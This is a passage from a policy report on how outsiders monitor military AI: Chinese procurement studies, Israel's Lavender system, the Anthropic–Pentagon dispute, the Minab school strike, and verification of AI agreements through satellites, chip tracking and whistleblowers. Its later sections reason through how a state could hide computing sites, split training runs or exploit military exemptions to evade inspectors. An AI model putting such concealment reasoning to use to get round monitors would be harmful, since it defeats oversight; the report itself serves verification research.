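A newer study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence firms and military-linked institutes were still the biggest winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were newer entrants with no declared state ownership. If the PLA buys from hundreds of ordinary technology companies, a treaty that covers only arms makers and army bases would miss a large part of its AI.

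The method misses secret purchases, which go through other channels and presumably include the most sensitive systems. It may also miss work that a military institute does for itself, since that may never produce a contract. Chinese sellers use the word "intelligent" as loosely as American ones use "AI", so a search can pick up products with very little AI in them. A notice records that a unit bought something, but not whether the product worked or anybody used it. These studies are therefore much better evidence of what the army wants and who supplies it than of how capable it has become.

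China's 2019 defence white paper describes warfare as becoming "intelligentised", meaning that AI will shape it as computers and networks did before. Bresnick (2024) read dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and found writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders would not trust. They may have exaggerated, since an officer who wants a bigger budget has reason to describe a problem as serious, but they were more candid than Chinese diplomats are at the UN.

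Researchers outside China learned of ChatBIT, the army-linked language model, because its developers published a paper about it. Reuters reporters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so a military unit can use one without a contract with the developer or a public notice.

Beijing can also cut off this source of information. In 2023 Chinese providers restricted foreign access to parts of CNKI, the main academic database, and Wind, a commercial one. If a study finds fewer notices next year, the army could have bought less or just advertised fewer of its purchases.

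### Wrecks and whistleblowers

Russia discloses little about AI in its weapons, but Ukraine recovers and examines some of them. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone contained a small computer with an Nvidia chip. Investigators can identify a drone's hardware fairly reliably by opening it up, but they learn less about what the software decides, and Ukraine has an interest in making Russian drones sound alarming. Few other countries could do the same, because the method depends on collecting an enemy's weapons during a war.

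The best information about Israel's military AI has come from soldiers. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers who described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to armed groups. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, and that staff knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It published no error rates that would settle the matter.

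In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft hadn't known, or hadn't asked, what the unit was doing until journalists told it. The company then investigated using its own business records, without looking at the recordings, and said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It cut the unit off from some storage and AI services.

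### What AI companies know about their military customers

Outsiders also learn about military AI from companies, because companies have shareholders, job applicants and rival bidders to talk to. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the leading American developers. The companies' announcements gave the sellers and the rough value of the deals, but not what the models would do on a classified network.

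The companies that supply the models may not know how armed forces use them either. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) set out the facts of Anthropic's work for the government in unusual detail. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Once Anthropic has delivered the model, it can't read the military's prompts, alter the model, shut it down or technically enforce its terms of use. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the company can't see the scores.

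A monitor who asked Anthropic what the Pentagon does with Claude would therefore learn almost nothing. But the risk scores suggest that software on a classified network can keep a rough record of worrying uses without showing the prompts to an outsider, although the Pentagon would control the record.

### The fight over "any lawful use"

These details became public because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still banned some uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and accept all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

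Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on citizens. The Pentagon's case was mainly about who decides how the military uses Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said the company had proposed that officers call it in real time to get an exception. That would be a serious drawback in a war. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

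Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had designed to address sabotage by adversaries.

Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the designation was illegal and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It added that the department was still free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.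 On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, but it had not done so by late November.

Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Soldiers now use models from OpenAI and xAI on Maven. Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single supplier, whichever it was.

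The Pentagon rejected two contract terms from an American company, which the company couldn't even enforce, but it might still accept a treaty with inspectors. It objected to a private company setting limits beyond the law, whereas in a treaty the government sets limits for itself. A ratified treaty is also part of US law, so an "any lawful use" clause would not cover anything the treaty banned. The dispute is better evidence of how suppliers will behave, because a company that wants military business now has a strong reason to accept the standard clause and not to argue in public. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* makes a similar point about the Washington ruling. If contractors do become quieter, outsiders will lose one of their better sources of information.

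### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran and the day after Trump's order against Anthropic, missiles hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Archived copies of the school's website show that it stood next to a Revolutionary Guards compound. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base.

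The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The military has not said publicly what those tools did in Minab.

Most of the rest comes from unnamed officials. Reuters reported within a week that a first internal inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible, and later that the staff who prepared the targets seemed to have used out-of-date intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) summarises both reports. In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that blamed old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for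 Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, relays the review's findings.

| Question | On the record | From unnamed officials | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | A UN mission blames the United States; Trump has said "I don't think it was us" | US forces, probably | The inquiry's conclusion |
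| Why was it a target? | It was beside a military compound | Old intelligence and images | The target file |
| What did AI do? | US forces used AI tools in the war | Maven recommended the site | What Maven displayed, and which model was involved |
| Who approved the strike? | Humans make final decisions, the military says | Little | Who it was, what they saw and how long they took |

"Maven recommended the site" could describe very different failures. The software might have misread a current image of a school, in which case the remedy is better software. Or it might have passed on an old database entry that listed the building as part of the base, as an analyst with a paper file could have done. The remedy then is better records and somebody with time to check them. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000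 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone looked at Minab, but it suggests that time was short.

The companies have added little. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Washington Post sources said Claude was part of Maven during the campaign (cited in McNamee, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026). His not knowing is believable, given what the California court found about how little the company can see, but it also means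 he couldn't know whether a human had considered this target properly. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final call, but he wasn't part of the inquiry.

In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account within a week. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was continuing. On the same day Hegseth announced a task force to find and prosecute leakers, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. Although the United States has free newspapers, an opposition in Congress and courts that publish documents, nine months later the public still can't tell whether AI caused the error. In a country without these institutions, the public might not have learned that AI was involved.

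### Why armed forces keep secrets, and why they publish anyway

Some of the secrecy around Minab has a sound military basis. A target file may reveal which Iranian sites the United States was watching and how. Knowing how Maven recognises targets, or how often it fails, would help Iran hide its launchers. Disclosure might also lead an ally that had shared intelligence for the strike to share less next time.

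These reasons don't cover everything the Pentagon has withheld. It could say how long an officer considered the target, how old the newest image was and whether anyone checked for a school, and none of that would help Iran hide a launcher. The likelier obstacles are embarrassment, legal risk (the UN mission found grounds to call the strike a war crime) and a president who has publicly said he doubts American forces were responsible. An international inspector would face both kinds of secrecy and have trouble telling them apart, because a ministry can cite "national security" for either.

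Armed forces also gain from publishing. Stories about 20 people doing the work of 2,000 may discourage an enemy, and they attract engineers and start-ups. The Pentagon's renamed Super Intelligence Office has a public website and describes its job as putting AI tools "in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale", according to a press release on Soldier Systems (2026), a military equipment site. China's army advertises its tenders to attract bids from companies outside the traditional arms industry. Allies need information too. When NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, its members had to learn something about the system they were paying for.

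Legislatures compel the remaining disclosures. A Senate committee asked for the GAO's audit, and the law requires the testing office to report every year. Foreign governments can learn more about the Pentagon's AI safeguards from either document than from any summit declaration, and they didn't have to negotiate for it. Congress could require more, such as a yearly count of serious AI failures, without any treaty. But legislators can also let this kind of disclosure shrink, and the Pentagon halved its testing office although Congress had not voted for the cut.

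Nearly everything in this record concerns closed programmes, such as Maven, Lavender and the PLA's targeting software, which outsiders know exist but don't know in detail. There is little evidence of covert programmes, but there would be little even if they were common. The nearest thing to an American example is Sentient, software that the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency, uses to decide where to point its satellites next. The agency had been developing it since about 2010, but the public knew very little about it until the agency released some documents in 2019.

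Maven would have been hard to keep secret because every combatant command uses it, a listed company sells it, and its users complain to reporters. A covert programme with fifty cleared staff and a model downloaded from the internet would issue no tenders, have no unhappy supplier, and leave no wreckage unless it went badly wrong. It would still need computers, so some researchers would rather look for the hardware.

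## How well hidden computing sites could be found

AI chips use a lot of electricity, give off heat and need people to look after them, and any of these can reveal a site that a government wants to keep secret. Several technical studies since 2023 have examined how big a site must be before outsiders would notice it. All are desk studies, and none includes a trial in which one team hid a cluster of chips and another tried to find it.

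*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, examines agreements that limit AI by limiting compute. Monitors of such an agreement would have three jobs: making sure that known sites follow the rules, tracking every new chip from the factory to a known site, and finding chips already at undeclared sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of monitoring as the amount of compute that matters shrinks. At a known site, monitors can watch each chip and, as a last resort, have the power cut. New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. But anyone searching for a hidden site has to pick it out from all the other buildings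 in a country, and the smaller the site, the more buildings look like it.

Some proposals for AI agreements ignore this problem. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two contain no method for finding hidden sites.

### The signs of a computing site

Satellite photographs show only the outside of a building, so analysts look for equipment that ordinary buildings lack. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the distinguishing features of an AI data centre. Low-resolution images taken over several months can also show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Photographs are useful for checking what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images did not match announcements at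 two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee.

Infrared cameras measure heat, which helps to show whether a building is in use. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and because they run around the clock, a data centre may stay at almost the same temperature day and night. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared as particularly promising for finding concealed sites. According to DataCentreNews UK, the British company SatVu says its thermal images have a resolution of 3.5 metres. That is sharp enough to pick out one hot building on an industrial estate. Drones and crewed aircraft can photograph a site in much finer detail and from the side, but a country can refuse to let them into its airspace.

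Electricity records can help identify a data centre because its demand is high and steady, whereas an office uses much less at night. But a foreign monitor needs the power company's cooperation to get them, and a state can generate its own power off the public grid. Power lines are easier to check. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that public satellite images already show the lines that feed aluminium smelters, which need about as much power as a large data centre. They doubt that any large data centre now runs on buried lines. They also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

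Signals intelligence is less useful for finding hidden computing sites than its reputation suggests, because the heaviest data traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, where an outside listener can't intercept it. Interception is probably more useful for detecting people's conversations about a project than for detecting its computers at work. Vibration and noise sensors can help with underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are only useful for checking a site that is already suspected.

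### Following chips from the factory

Chip makers and distributors know whom they sold to, and customs offices record much of what crosses a border. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from companies that build servers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also proposes monitoring purchases of other data centre equipment. A classified programme probably has to buy from the same few suppliers as everyone else, so there may be records of its first purchases even if none of them give its location.

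Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much outsiders can find out. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. The buildings it had located held only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI therefore knew who owned more than 12 million other chips but hadn't found the buildings that held them. It was looking only for very large sites, so a wider search could find more, and an intelligence agency would presumably do better.

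Of the remaining chips, about 4.5 million in total, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million chips would be enough for one of the largest data centres in the world.

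Monitors could do much better with chips that are already on a register, by checking a random sample. Baker and colleagues propose sampling chips throughout their lives, from manufacture to destruction. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. If monitors pick n chips at random and ask to see each one, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 95 per cent for 300 checks. If the country moves 1,000 chips instead, monitors need about 3,000 checks for the same result, which is still far less work than searching a country for a building. But sampling can't detect chips that never got onto the register, such as the million or so unaccounted for.

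Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors could track every new chip perfectly, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Chips already hidden would become obsolete over the following years. A state that expected an agreement would therefore do best to set chips aside before signing.

### Why small sites disappear

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. A site of that size is hard to miss. The table covers smaller sites, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis and their rounder figure of one megawatt per thousand chips. The last row uses the same ratio and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

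| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | What else looks similar | Could satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large cooling plant and heavy power lines | Big industrial plants | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Long cooling units on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Probably not |
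| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings | No |
| 8 | Under 10 kW | Nothing | A handful of homes | No |

Computing sites are much harder to detect below about 10 megawatts because they can do without cooling towers, which are economic only for heat loads above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers but fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building gives an analyst good reason to look more closely. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

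Power records become less useful at about the same point. In 2023 two other researchers estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one, though the estimate probably left out many in China. They put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. At that size, investigators would have far more sites to check than just data centres, because supermarkets also draw steady power for their refrigerators.

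The 10-megawatt threshold depends heavily on one program, which Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, and the largest was 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They don't report how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, an agency that scanned a million buildings would have about 1,000 false leads to investigate.

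Computing sites are harder to find when a state deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not in that case rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They also say they have not studied concealment enough and are very uncertain about what a determined state could hide.

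Combining methods will find some sites that a single method would miss. For example, a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw a suspicious amount of power. If three independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of finding a site, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 66 per cent. In practice the combined chance would be lower, because a smaller site is harder to find by any of these methods. It has less cooling, uses less power, buys fewer chips and employs fewer people.

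### A threshold that keeps moving

Large training runs no longer have to happen in one place. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each centre would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which makes it too small for satellites to detect reliably. Splitting the work might add 30 per cent to the cost, which they think a determined government would pay. The method isn't proven at the largest scale, but companies have strong commercial reasons to develop it.

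Hardware and software are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that AI chips' performance per watt rises 1.6-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. At these rates, matching a 130-megawatt training run would take 27 megawatts after one year and under 6 megawatts after two. The leading companies would have newer models by then, but the older model reproduced at a hidden site would still be good enough for many military jobs.

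If a government responds by lowering the threshold for monitoring, it soon has to cover clusters too small for anyone to find by searching. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, roughly one six-hundredth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. Such a rule would depend almost entirely on owners declaring their clusters and on neighbours, suppliers or employees reporting those who don't.

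Research is harder still to detect. About half of the advances Scher discusses, citing work by Peter Barnett, needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A single server has that capacity and draws about as much power as nine American homes. Testing such ideas at full scale takes far more chips, but researchers disagree about how much a shortage of chips would hold a team back. A search for big sites might therefore catch a covert project only when the project tries to build its final model, after years of undetected research.

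### People who might talk

Human sources could reveal a hidden site even if the building has no cooling towers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

The more people know about a secret project, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. Suppose that each person who knows has one chance in a thousand of revealing it in any year, and that each decides independently. With 1,254 people, the chance that the secret gets out within a year is 71 per cent. With 287 it is 25 per cent. With 30, the number who knew the full story at the Soviet institute Vector, it is 3 per cent in one year and 26 per cent over ten. Security services also choose people for their loyalty and watch them afterwards,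 which would lower these odds, but electricians and cleaners who were never told the secret may guess part of it.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make whistleblowing easier. Employees could see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the monitors, so that they would recognise a false declaration. Monitors could also meet staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence someone unnoticed. As an example of a financial incentive, Scher cites the American financial regulator's scheme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

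Most of these measures need the host government's help, so they suit commercial laboratories much better than covert military projects. A government that hides a project will not put the project's staff on the interview list, and it can treat anyone who contacts a foreign monitor as a spy. A large reward and asylum for the family might still persuade someone to report it, but that person would first have to get out of the country.

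National intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the host's consent by recruiting agents, intercepting messages and following payments for chips, equipment and specialist staff. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. Arms control treaties since the SALT agreement of 1972 have expressly allowed each side to use national technical means, such as satellites, and forbidden the other to interfere. Armed forces could accept the same clause in an AI agreement fairly easily, since their rivals already watch them from space. Smaller countries would then have to trust what the United States or China told them, and either might exaggerate a finding, or withhold it to protect a source.

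### How confident the experts are

Scher and Thiergart agree with Baker and colleagues that following chips is more promising than searching for secret buildings, but the two groups disagree about how well several other methods would work.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of dozens of methods. They give satellites, infrared images, human sources and financial intelligence their top rating, and estimate that each would take less than a year to set up. The rating measures whether a government could start using a method, not whether the method would find anything. They think searching for secret data centres is "unlikely to be the load-bearing part" of an agreement, unless the only sites that matter are very large, with more than about 50,000 chips. In their ratings, they also assume political determination like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They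 call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have little confidence in most of the estimates.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that if one fails another may still work. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could be enough to verify an agreement. Baker and colleagues leave out satellite images and public information because a capable state could get around them. These sources still have some use, since a state that wants to avoid satellites may have to bring in specialist builders who could talk.

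The sharpest disagreement is about whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower schemes and interviews to be effective, citing strong precedent. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits the second view better, because it ran for about 18 years before a defector exposed it.

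Scher and Thiergart also disagree with Baker and colleagues about chips that report their own location. Such a chip would answer signals from several servers, and the delay in each reply would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart think the idea is highly feasible within two to four years. Baker and colleagues see severe, unsolved problems with the security of AI chips in general, and warn that a fix could mean replacing millions of them. Scher and Thiergart share some of this concern, since they doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a state. A defence ministry would also object that the chips would show monitors where the army keeps its computers, which neither set of ratings covers.

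Researchers also disagree about small sites. Scher and Thiergart fear that monitors will have to cover clusters of only a few thousand chips. Baker and colleagues aim only to cover projects that use thousands of chips for months, and think that sampling and whistleblowers could detect such a project even if its chips were scattered. They accept that no agreement can keep a given amount of computing out of reach forever. They see monitoring as a way to give governments time to understand the most capable systems and prepare defences before those systems spread.

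### What open sources found at Horinger

Epoch AI's work on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia shows what outsiders can learn about a large Chinese site without entering it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus with three zones. Satellite images show that new buildings there replaced villages, and Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large AI models.

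Analysts looked at a building's fans to judge whether it was in use. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* classed one building as operational in August 2026 because its structure was complete and some of its cooling-tower fans showed coloured smears in the image. A satellite camera can record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade leaves smears that a still one does not.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, and projects that capacity will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Cottier and Bye put the site at about 7 per cent of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They also estimate that the site could have up to 286 megawatts for AI, but that figure may include buildings that are not yet running.

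These figures imply 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent at Horinger, compared with about 1.3 for actual H100s. At that rate, 10 megawatts would support fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents instead of nearly 8,000. Less efficient chips need more power and cooling for the same work, so a covert Chinese site would be easier to spot if it relied on Huawei's hardware.

The estimate is good evidence that analysts can size a site from open sources, but little evidence that they could find a hidden one, because Huawei did not conceal the campus. The estimate also depends on guesses about which chips are inside. Satellite images don't show them, so Epoch AI inferred from company statements and from which chips were available that they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. If the buildings held more efficient chips, the same cooling equipment could support considerably more computing. No inspector has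 published a count to check the estimate against.

National totals are even less certain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds in China, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. It reports that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. A hidden site of 130 megawatts would be about 0.5 per cent of the tracked total. Nobody could notice it by comparing national figures, so investigators would have to find the site itself.

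Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses some data centres because no news report, rumour or database mentions them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The many sites under 100 megawatts could also add up to a lot of computing, although satellites should be reliable at a tenth of that size. Finding the right photograph is much harder than recognising a data centre in it, and Epoch AI relies on people having written about the site to know where to look.

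### What a building doesn't reveal

Even a perfect analysis of a building may not show outsiders who uses it and how much, according to Epoch AI's website, as quoted by 404 Media. Cottier and Bye think the Horinger campus probably serves many kinds of customer, and the images would look the same whether or not the Chinese army was one of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing without better information on customers, and suggests making suppliers check who their customers are. Such checks would help with chips that foreign companies sell or rent to China, but not with chips that Huawei supplies to a Chinese ministry.

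Finding large sites would be most useful against a government that was secretly training a frontier model from scratch. Most military AI on public record doesn't require such training. ChatBIT, the Chinese army's language model, was built on a model that Meta had already released. Target-recognition software has to be small enough to run on a drone. A single server with eight H100s has enough memory to run many of the language models that anyone can download, and an intelligence unit could use such a server to summarise reports or sort intercepts.

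Some military uses do need more chips. An army would need a great many if thousands of staff officers were using language models at once during a war, and Maven shows that at least one army is heading that way. But the army could house those chips in a computer room at an ordinary headquarters, which rivals already know about and have no right to enter, so it wouldn't need a secret building.

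## How exempt or shielded military sites would weaken monitoring

If armed forces can keep inspectors out of a known headquarters, they don't need a secret building to hide AI work. Suppose the United States, China and other states sign an agreement that bans very large training runs. Each member must declare all its AI chips, including those of its armed forces, but certain military sites are exempt from inspection, so inspectors may not enter them. Other military sites may be shielded, which means inspectors can enter but see only part of what is there. No such agreement exists, so the figures in the next few paragraphs are invented.

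### Forbidden work with declared chips

In a hypothetical case, a state declares 1,000,000 chips, and a forbidden training run needs 50,000 chips for three months. If inspectors' counts are off by 1 per cent, the state can hide 10,000 chips, which is too few for a run. But if the agreement exempts 100,000 chips at military sites, the state could do two forbidden runs there at once, and even a perfect count would not reveal them because every chip would be declared.

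A state willing to wait could finish the run on the 10,000 hidden chips. The run needs 150,000 chip-months of work, so it would take 15 months if the software scaled perfectly. In the same time, the 100,000 exempt chips could finish ten such runs.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. More accurate counting elsewhere is therefore mostly wasted effort while the exemption stands. Koopmanschap and Barten set a stricter limit, arguing that any capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. In the example, that means exempting fewer than 50,000 chips, but the safe ceiling is 40,000 because a cheat could combine exempt chips with the 10,000 that inspectors might miss. This ceiling would have to cover all exempt sites together, since developers can split a training run between sites.

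The ceiling would also have to fall quickly. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the forbidden run would need about 17,000 chips after one year, and the safe ceiling would be under 7,000. After two years the run would need fewer than 6,000 chips, few enough to hide within the counting error. An army that had reluctantly accepted a ceiling of 40,000 chips would be unlikely to give up 33,000 of them a year later.

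A limit on chips helps only if computing power is a good guide to danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesises that compute tracks certain risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally, and calls for shared systems to monitor compute. But the hypothesis doesn't fit the many military systems that need few chips.

### Civilian projects under military cover

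A government could also use the exemption to shelter civilian projects without moving any chips. It could designate a company's data centre as a defence site, or let the company rent spare capacity on an army cluster. If the army needs only 30,000 of its 100,000 exempt chips, it could rent out the other 70,000, more than enough for one prohibited training run. A company held back by the agreement would have a strong commercial reason to seek such an arrangement, and the army would get early use of the resulting model.

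The company could also train a model up to the permitted size in a monitored data centre, then copy it to an exempt site and continue training there. Inspectors would have a complete and accurate record of the training in the data centre but no record of the training at the exempt site.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state could put nominally civilian chips to military use. They also say that some states might let chips "go missing" and send them to a secret data centre. A state's claim to have lost chips is plausible only if chips sometimes go missing for innocent reasons. An exemption for military sites would give the state a better excuse, because it could say that the chips are at a base closed to inspectors.

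One partial remedy is to make exemptions scarce and public. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests allowing each state a limited number of exempt sites or computing jobs at first and tightening the limit over time. Other states could then use the number and size of the exemptions to estimate roughly how much computing goes to military AI, much as inspectors would know how much nuclear fuel a navy had withdrawn from their checks. If a state's exempt chips rose from 100,000 to 160,000 in a year, other states would see the increase but wouldn't know whether the army had expanded its intelligence work or a company had moved its computing to an exempt site.

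The definition of a military site matters as much as the number of exempt sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty that would gather chips into monitored centres, but notes in its commentary that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the danger they pose. If such an agreement also exempted military facilities from inspection, it would close the largest civilian clusters to inspectors too.

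### When a sealed building stops being suspicious

Exemptions also make it harder to interpret what satellites and informants find. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that a state is breaking the agreement at 5 per cent, and that a sealed site with a large power supply appears in 80 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of innocent cases. The table applies these figures, which are also hypothetical, to 1,000 cases, 50 of which are violations. In the right-hand column, the agreement permits closed military sites, so sites like this appear in 60 per cent of innocent cases.

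| | Closed sites are rare | Closed sites are lawful and common |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with a sealed site | 40 | 40 |
| Innocent cases with a sealed site | 95 | 570 |
| Chance of a violation if there is a sealed site | 30% | 7% |
| Chance of a violation if there isn't one | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Where closed sites are rare, finding one raises the analyst's estimate from 5 per cent to about 30 (40 cases out of 135), which would justify a diplomatic protest or a closer look. Where they are common, the same satellite picture raises the estimate only to about 7 per cent (40 out of 610). It would take about seven independent clues this weak to match one from before the exemption. Finding no closed site is also less reassuring than it was.

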